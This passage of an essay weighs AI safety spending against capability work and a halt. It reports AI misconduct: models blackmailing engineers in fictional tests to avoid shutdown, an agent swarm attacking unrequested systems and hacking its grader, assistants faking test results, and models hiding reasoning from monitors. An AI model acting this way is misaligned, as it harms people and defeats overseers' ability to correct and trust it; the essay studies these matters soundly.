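Capability research produces quick results. A model scores higher on a programming test or answers faster, and the company can charge for the improvement within weeks. Safety research succeeds by preventing harm, which is harder to observe. Suppose a company's models have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and safety research halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises from about 82 to about 90 percent. The company will probably avoid a catastrophe either way, so ten years without one is almost no evidence that the research worked.

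Researchers can instead test models for dangerous abilities, but those tests are often inconclusive too. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such a study ends, a more powerful model exists. It wrote that this uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

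As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude from its tests that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that conclusion could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Accidents do give feedback, but it comes late. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown in his September essay, and one was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The difficulty of measuring safety is documented. Managers plausibly fund less safety work for this reason, but that is a guess.

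Pay is a weaker explanation than it first appears, but it does pull people out of universities and government. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts yearly pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for a typical researcher at a frontier company, and over $30 million for a few stars. Britain's AI Security Institute needed a special hiring process to compete for specialists, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) predicts the same problem for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's inside an AI company. Karpf argues that if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

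But these figures compare employers, and the frontier companies hire safety researchers too. A safety researcher who moves from a university to Anthropic may keep doing safety research for many times the salary. To show that pay causes the imbalance, we would need to compare what safety and capability researchers of similar skill earn within one company. The companies' high salaries clearly make independent safety research expensive, and they draw more of the people who could check the companies into working for them.

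Access to models has a similar effect. Some safety research needs a frontier model, and only a few companies have one before its release. If Amodei is right that researchers had too little to study in the models of 2023, someone has to fund a lot of capability research before much useful safety research is possible, and the companies that fund it then decide who may study the result. Anthropic's fear that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it paused rests on the same idea.

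This dependence applies to work on unreleased models and on how companies train them. But outsiders can study released models, including those whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Most of the safety papers of 2026 had no link to a known safety organisation, so much of the field already works without special access.

### Less troubling explanations

The imbalance is not necessarily a mistake. Capability research may need more hardware, since training a frontier model takes far more chips than most safety research does. A small share of computing power for safety may also be sensible if adding more brings quickly diminishing returns. Gan assumes that quadrupling safety's share would make safety knowledge grow only one and a half times as fast, but nobody knows the true figure. Hardware needs probably explain much of the gap in computing power and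 spending, but they cannot explain why safety also accounts for only a small minority of staff and papers.

A second possible explanation is that safety research has few good projects to fund. Amodei's view of the 2023 models supports this for earlier years, and the growth in safety papers since then fits it. But that growth also makes it a poor explanation for today, because researchers could hardly have written so many more papers if they had nothing to work on. The number of papers doesn't show how many reduce the risk of catastrophe, however. Anthropic also lists unsolved problems in its plans, such as finding a way to attack its own systems that outperforms hundreds of outside bug hunters. Some important problems may still have no promising approach, and more money would do little to solve those.

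One objection is that commercial pressure rewards safety, since customers want AI that does what they ask. OpenAI's job advertisement for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* calls reducing such risks "paramount" to the company's ability to keep deploying models safely. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* likewise says that a risky release could damage trust and reputation, which might outweigh the short-term pressure to hurry.

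Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines how far this pressure reaches. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. This gives an agent that cares partly about profit a reason to divert less, so the market restrains it without a regulator.

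But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm at once, and each investor assumes it cannot affect that chance. In the version with a single industry, investors can therefore build too much AI capacity. Everyone could gain if firms together shifted a little spending from capacity to checking what the agents do, but a single firm has too little reason to do so. In one example with two industries, however, the market builds too little capacity.

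Pinter also asked frontier language models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied little diversion and little added danger for now. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the quantities they were estimating. The theory still gives a sensible reason to expect companies to work on problems that customers will pay to fix, such as coding assistants that fake their test results. Companies have less reason to work on slightly lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, because no customer pays extra for that.

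### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but believes a company can also use competition to raise standards. In a "race to the top", a careful company publishes its safety methods for others to adopt and shows that responsible practices are compatible with success. Much of the pressure on other companies comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

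There is good evidence that companies copy some of each other's safety practices. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count a total of 11 companies besides Anthropic that have done so. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. Public and political pressure was growing at the same time, so Anthropic's example may not fully explain these changes. The evidence also covers only policies and safeguards, and does not show that any company moved people or computing power from capability research to safety.

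Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race there too, and that even its own safety standards, the "top" of this race, are far from adequate. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still raise standards, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for being in front. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, giving other companies a false impression.

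The two effects are hard to compare because nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals. Karpf expects commercial interests to prevail when they conflict with Anthropic's mission, and notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Amodei's response to such criticism is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

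The history of Anthropic's safety policy suggests that the race to the top works for safeguards that don't threaten a company's lead. Anthropic says that its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons were feasible at reasonable cost, and practices of that sort spread. But Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, which could have lost it the lead. It now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguard if the costs are comparable.

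## How much effort would the risks justify?

Even if companies copied every good safeguard from each other, safety would probably remain a small share of AI research. That isn't necessarily a mistake, just as it isn't a mistake to spend far more on cars than on seat belts. The right split depends on how much good additional spending would do on each side. If another billion dollars would do more good in safety research than in capability research, money should move to safety until another billion would do equal good in either, whether safety ends up with 5 percent of the total or 50.

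### A worked example

The benefit of extra safety research depends on the probability of catastrophe, the value at stake, and how far the research lowers the probability. Here is the calculation for the United States, with the risk and the effect of the research chosen for illustration:

1. AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.
2. The country has 340 million people, and American government agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The value at stake is 340 million × 10 million = 3,400 trillion dollars, and 1 percent of that is 34 trillion.
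3. An extra 10 billion dollars of safety research cuts the risk by a hundredth, from 1 to 0.99 percent. That is worth 34 trillion × 0.01 = 340 billion dollars, or 34 times the cost.

Suppose that 10 billion dollars of capability research would bring the public benefits worth 50 billion. Spending the money on safety research would still be better if it cut the risk by more than about 0.15 percent of its present size. Capability research looks worse if it also adds to the risk, since an increase of 0.1 percent of the present size would cost 34 billion dollars, about two-thirds of the benefit.

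Each additional 10 billion dollars spent on reducing risk will usually achieve less than the one before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss and is often far smaller. If the result carried over to AI, the limit in this example would be about 12.5 trillion dollars, which is too high to constrain spending in practice.

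### Jones's estimate

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turns this reasoning into a model. A typical person divides their income over the next ten years between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the danger is over. Jones assumes that people will develop AI regardless, and the baseline gives no weight to future generations. The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys no more expected life than it costs in lost consumption. That condition can be written as

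s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk and δ is the probability of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

For a quick estimate, Jones takes η = 0.01 and δ = 1 percent. V is about 180, because 10 million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending about 1.8 percent of GDP could be justified.

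The full model has spending become less effective as it grows. In the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk remains however much people spend, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
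|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as everyone alive today | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, because less money finishes the job.

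The case for a large budget is less certain than these figures suggest. Spending is worth starting only if the first dollar saves more than a dollar's worth of expected life, and in the baseline it saves about three dollars' worth. If spending were five times less effective, or if the risk started at 0.1 percent, the first dollar would save less than a dollar's worth and the best budget would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent and the other inputs varying widely. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

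Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than 310 billion dollars, a year to reduce AI's risks. That is nearly 800 times the top of Longterm Wiki's range for safety funding. Not all of it would have to go to research, since Jones doesn't specify in the model what the money buys. Jones mainly compares this spending with the response to Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity. By that standard, income lost through slower AI development would also count as spending.

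*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) agrees that society should invest significantly but doubts that it values its own survival as highly as the model assumes. Chevalier bases this on what Americans pay for protection against asteroids, which can also kill everyone. By Chevalier's estimate, spending about 3 billion dollars lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That implies a value of about 0.75 million dollars per life, a tenth of the 7.5 million that Jones uses after allowing for the ten-year wait.

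With Chevalier's value in Jones's model, the best budget is zero at a 1 percent risk, 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk, and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. The last figure is the same as before because a tenfold rise in the risk exactly offsets a tenfold fall in the value of life. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks between 5 and 10 percent, although not specifically for the next ten years. A society that believed those estimates should therefore spend heavily, even if it cared as little about extinction as asteroid budgets suggest.

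Low spending on asteroids doesn't show that low spending is right. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge. Spending may also be low because a country pays the whole cost of its precautions but shares the benefit with the world.

None of this depends on counting people who might live in later centuries. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They think an argument based on future generations would demand too much, including extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

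### What would complete safety be worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk a planner acting for all humanity should accept, and how much the planner should pay to remove it. They imagine AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over society's main decisions. If the AI's goals suit human flourishing, consumption grows by 30 percent a year in their baseline, compared with 1.75 percent without a takeover. If its goals don't, everyone dies at once.

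Let W₀ be the total value of the future without a takeover and W₁ its value with safe AI, with later years counting for less in both. The planner should accept a probability p of extinction only if (1 − p) × W₁ is at least W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁. In the baseline this is 0.28 percent.

That figure depends above all on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, Growiec and Prettner's results are:

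| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When risk aversion is above 1, the value of a year of life has a fixed ceiling, however wealthy people become. If people are already close to that ceiling, faster growth gives them little, while extinction takes away almost everything. The growth rate therefore has much less effect on how much risk is acceptable. At a risk aversion of 1.5, raising growth from 5 to 40 percent a year increases the acceptable risk only from about 0.11 to 0.30 percent.

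How close people are to the ceiling depends on how far above subsistence their present consumption is assumed to be. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the value of a year with consumption C is 2(1 − 1/√C), where C = 1 is bare subsistence and the ceiling is 2. The published results fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would mean a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. People would then already be at 99.5 percent of the ceiling. If present consumption were 100 times subsistence, they would be at 90 percent, and the acceptable risk under the same formula would be about 6 percent. That is within the range of researchers' median estimates, so the model would no longer clearly rule out developing the AI.

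Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that arrive later. If extinction were certain, the planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept it.

For their second question, they assume that nobody can stop AI development and calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee that the AI is safe. They set risk aversion at 1 here, which makes the answer smaller. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption. To remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25 percent in the baseline, and at least 10 percent under every combination of growth and discounting they try. This result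 is less sensitive to the assumptions than the 0.28 percent figure. With present consumption at 100 times subsistence, the 25 percent falls only to about 19 percent.

The 10 percent payment is for a world where an AI takeover has happened and the total risk of extinction is about 2 percent. Growiec and Prettner overstate the result when they say it holds even for the very low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses the danger. His estimate is below 0.01 percent, some 200 times lower, and in their own illustration it is that low mainly because a takeover almost never happens.

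They conclude that humanity vastly underinvests in safety. But they calculated the value of eliminating the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do. A safety budget has to depend on how much risk the money removes, so Jones's model is more useful for setting one.

### The call for a third

Policy proposals usually specify a share for safety without basing it on this arithmetic. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). They estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. It has since dismantled the team that was to do that work.

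The share of conference papers on safety has risen since then. Anthropic devotes 6 percent of its R&D computing power to safety, which is still less than a fifth of the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues recommended, although they meant a share of budgets.

In Gan's scenario, raising safety's share of research to a third would mean nearly quadrupling the computing power used for safety. Because Gan assumes diminishing returns, this would speed up learning only about 1.5 times. Giving safety all the company's chips would speed it up only 2.7 times.

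Such modest gains can still be worth having. Gan also considers a company that moves chips from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, so that customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger was lower. These results assume that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan fitted that number to the AI Futures Project's guesses about what regulation could achieve, so the results depend on those guesses.

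### Does safety research work?

All of these calculations depend on how much research reduces the risks, and the best evidence for that comes from experiments on narrower problems. In 2025 Anthropic showed that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of training Claude out of such behaviour.

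The researchers began with the obvious method, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also gave good ethical reasons for its choices, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 percent. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. This worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text, but only if Claude first rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's published principles for its behaviour. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 percent.

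So the same safety budget can buy very different amounts of protection, depending on the quality of the ideas. Jones's single number for the effectiveness of spending doesn't show this variation. Test scores can also be misleading. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while training on advice did improve the audit results. A company that relied on the dilemmas could spend a lot and get a nearly perfect score for a model that was little safer, and the test would no longer help it notice the problem.

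The experiments used older models, and nobody knows how to convert a lower blackmail rate into a lower probability of catastrophe.

Interpretability has also had mixed results. For years Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) describes as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Two leading teams have therefore scaled back a long-term programme before completing it, though their present tools may well build on the earlier work.

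One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading models' written reasoning, so some safety research only replaces protection that is becoming less effective. Jones's model doesn't include this decline. If such declines are common, a given budget lowers the risk by less than the model implies, but cutting the budget is also more dangerous.

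One of the clearer successes was on a problem that Anthropic's plans had listed as unsolved, which was to attack its own safeguards at least as well as all its outside bug hunters combined. In February 2026, Anthropic was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October with an automated system. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had stated the goal and the comparison in advance.

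The worked example breaks even if another 10 billion dollars lowers the risk by one part in 3,400, and results like these make it hard to believe that the reduction would be smaller than that. But they don't come close to supporting a precise figure such as 15.8 percent of GDP.

### Too much money, side effects and relabelling

There are too few researchers to absorb a sudden, large increase in funding. If a researcher costs a million dollars a year, 310 billion dollars would pay for 310,000 of them, but the 2025 headcount found about 600 in technical safety. The marginal argument, however, is only about the next increase in funding, and a modest increase doesn't require hundreds of thousands of new experts. AI systems can also do some of the work, as when Claude helped write its own training data for Kutasov and colleagues. Safety research could be worth funding even if much of the money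 were wasted, because in the worked example it would still break even if 97 percent of the money achieved nothing. The sensible response to the shortage is to raise budgets in stages and check what each stage achieves.

A more serious worry is that safety research can also make AI more capable, which would bring the danger closer. The value of the research then depends on its net effect on risk. If 10 billion dollars of research lowered the risk by 1 percent of its present size but also added 0.3 percent by speeding up capabilities, the net reduction would still be worth 238 billion dollars. For some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, the two effects might cancel out. Funders who share this worry can favour work with fewer commercial uses, such as tests for dangerous abilities.

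Finally, a company that has to reach a target can relabel ordinary work as safety. A target for "safety and ethical use", like the one from 2024, would make this easy because it could include routine work on fairness and reliability. The AI Futures Project would count only safety research that a company makes public, so that outsiders can see what it is. Publication exposes crude relabelling, but it doesn't show that the work reduces danger. Funders and regulators could also ask for results, with goals set in advance, as Anthropic did for its bug hunting. The experiments on Claude suggest that outsiders should run the tests and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

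## What would be lost if AI work stopped?

Unlike a larger safety budget, a halt would end AI development, and people would lose whatever benefits more capable AI would have brought. Researchers can measure the benefits AI has already brought, but they can only forecast the largest ones.

### Benefits people can measure

Some of the best evidence comes from driverless cars. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles on similar streets. The difference is 82 percent, or 841 injury crashes over the whole distance.

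Waymo based the human rate on police records, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raised the rate because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56, and the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently reviewed Waymo's crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles but only 64 crashes. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix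 and 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study and often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Empty seats probably don't explain most of the difference. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and whether an airbag goes off depends more on the force of the impact than on the number of passengers.

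In medicine the scores are more dramatic, but the evidence is further from real patients. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system that guides language models through diagnosis, on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same test, explains how it works. The physician or AI system starts with little information, asks questions and orders tests one step at a time, and gives a diagnosis when ready. A separate language model has the case file and releases information on request.

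MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of these cases in results Microsoft published in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, which are a better guide to everyday medicine, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. But the physicians worked without the specialist teams a hospital could call on, and a simulation cannot show whether patients would recover sooner. Microsoft plans a hospital study but has given no start date.

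In a study published in April 2026, researchers gave the written records of real emergency patients to a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, Smithsonian magazine reports. From the records available at check-in, o1 found the exact diagnosis or a close one 67 percent of the time, which R&D World describes as more than 10 percent better than two physicians. Later in the visit, its lead was between 2 and 10 percent. The model was older than Microsoft's and the task was different, but the smaller lead is a reason not to expect Microsoft's 47-point gap in a hospital.

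Hospitals also use more specialised systems. Mercy (2026), an American hospital group, says it introduced 13 AI imaging tools at more than 50 hospitals in four months, and that they now analyse about 2.5 million cases a year. One of them flagged a small blood clot in the lung of a patient being scanned for another reason. Mercy published these figures with the company that supplies the tools. The figures show how much hospitals use the tools, but not how many patients benefit.

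### Forecasts of cures and growth

The predicted benefits are far larger. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly accelerate economic growth, though he gives no growth rate. He has a company to promote, and AI's success at diagnosis is weak evidence that it will produce cures. Cures also need trials in people, which take time however quickly AI produces ideas. But even if these benefits came more slowly, they would matter a great deal. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

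About 170,000 people die every day, the figure Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to model when to launch a superintelligent AI. That is 62 million deaths a year. If more capable AI would prevent a tenth of them, each year of a halt would, by this rough estimate, lead to about 6 million more deaths.

The deaths that AI would have prevented during a year's halt would equal about 0.08 percent of the 8 billion people alive. So if the halt lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points, it would, on average, save more of today's people than it lost. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.8 percentage points. These figures count every death equally. Counting years of life would usually favour the halt more, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill the young too. The exception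 is if AI also greatly extended life, since each person saved from old age would then gain many more years.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Economic growth is harder to weigh against extinction, because one is measured in money and the other in lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) offers a way to compare them. The figures below come from this working paper, which became a journal article in 2024.

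Suppose that running an advanced AI for a year raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society has to decide how many years to run it. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v ≤ g.

Americans value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars and consume about 40,000 dollars a year, so v is about 6. The first year of AI therefore costs 0.01 × 6, or 6 percent of consumption, and brings 10 percent, so running it is worthwhile. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop running AI when v reaches 10.

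How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and which also drove Growiec and Prettner's results. At a risk aversion of 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Raising v from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. At a risk aversion of 2, v equals 7C − 1, where C is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when C is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes only four and a half years.

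| Risk aversion | Consumption at the best stopping point (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year costs 12 percent of consumption and brings a gain of only 10 percent, so society should never start. Starting is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. This limit is the same at every level of risk aversion because Jones sets v at 6 today in every case, so risk aversion affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start. Jones says the 1 and 2 percent risks are made up. Nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to distinguish between them, but in the top row, raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the answer from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it.

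### Longer lives change the answer

In a second model by Jones, society either adopts the AI and faces a single, immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it and grows at 2 percent a year. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk that society should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
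|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth adds surprisingly little value in the lower rows. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life today has six-sevenths of its maximum possible value. Infinite consumption would add the last seventh, but because Jones discounts later years, ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway. The remaining gain is one-fourteenth of the maximum, so the acceptable risk is also one-fourteenth, or 7.1 percent.

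Longer lives are worth much more because this ceiling doesn't apply to them. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year on top of the death rate. With a 1 percent death rate, a person can expect 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Someone who cared only about this gain should accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent.

If AI cured only enough diseases to lower the death rate to 0.9 percent, the same calculation would give 5 percent. So the case for accepting a large risk depends on AI greatly slowing ageing or preventing most other causes of death, and there is no evidence yet that it can do either.

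Jones acknowledges that his model also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden extended the model to include safety progress during a pause and, after a correction in August 2025, found that some pause is best in at least some cases. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, and they should accept less risk than the table allows.

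### Future generations

One reason to consider extinction worse is that it would prevent all future lives. But delaying technology may also prevent future lives, and *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10¹⁰ people around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at any one time. If each person lives for a century, delaying the settlement of these stars by a century means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 30 trillion fewer lives. Bostrom gives a rounder figure of over ten trillion. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century.

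Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future has a billion good years in it, a year's delay loses a billionth of its value, while raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point gains at least a hundredth. That gain would justify a delay of at least 10 million years (0.01 × 1 billion), in line with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

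The result depends on counting distant years almost as much as near ones. If each year counts 1 percent less than the year before, a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of only about a year. Philosophers who want to maximise total welfare usually reject such discounting, but governments routinely use it.

Bostrom's argument supports a long delay but not a permanent halt. If people can't settle the stars without advanced AI, giving it up forever would be an existential catastrophe in his sense, because it would permanently limit humanity's potential. On this view, a halt that lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points but had a 10 percent chance of never ending would do more harm than good. The delay must also be reasonably safe, because other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, would continue.

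The balance is different on the person-affecting view, which judges policy only by its effects on people who already exist. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would kill the people alive now, but a delay would also be bad if it let them die of old age before a cure arrived. Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, even if people alive today have only a small chance of living to enjoy the benefits.

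### The case for a long halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that building it would almost certainly kill everyone. However large the benefits might be, nobody would be alive to enjoy them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want nations to enforce a global ban. Bostrom, who disagrees with them, describes the ban as covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms.

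If they are right about the probability, ordinary values are enough to reject the gamble. A 99 percent chance of extinction is above every limit in Jones's table, so even someone who cared nothing about future generations and hoped for infinite wealth and a 200-year life could reject it.

Even someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong can arrive at a high risk of extinction. Suppose a person gives them a one in five chance of being right, with a 95 percent risk of extinction if they are and 2 percent if they aren't. The overall risk is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 2 = 20.6 percent. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, that is far too high to accept for growth alone, though it would be acceptable if AI also doubled life expectancy.

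Their premise that nobody knows how to make such a system safe has support from people who build AI. Amodei says the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems also tried to hack the program grading its work, and that agents sacrificed themselves for the group. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

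Not knowing how to make AI safe doesn't mean it is nearly certain to kill everyone, and the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates could easily be too high or too low. In Jones's model, a 5 to 10 percent risk is not worth taking for growth if risk aversion is 2 or 3. The exception is infinite wealth, which would justify a risk in the lower part of that range if risk aversion is 2. Doubled lifespans would justify a risk of 5 to 10 percent.

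Bostrom says Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Future generations would lose almost nothing from a delay of 70 years, but most adults alive today would not live to see the end of it, so for them it would be the same as a permanent halt.

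### What people could keep using

A halt to frontier AI work would not require people to switch off the systems they already have, so Mercy could keep its imaging tools. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, before the present generation of chatbots, so driverless cars don't need the newest language model.

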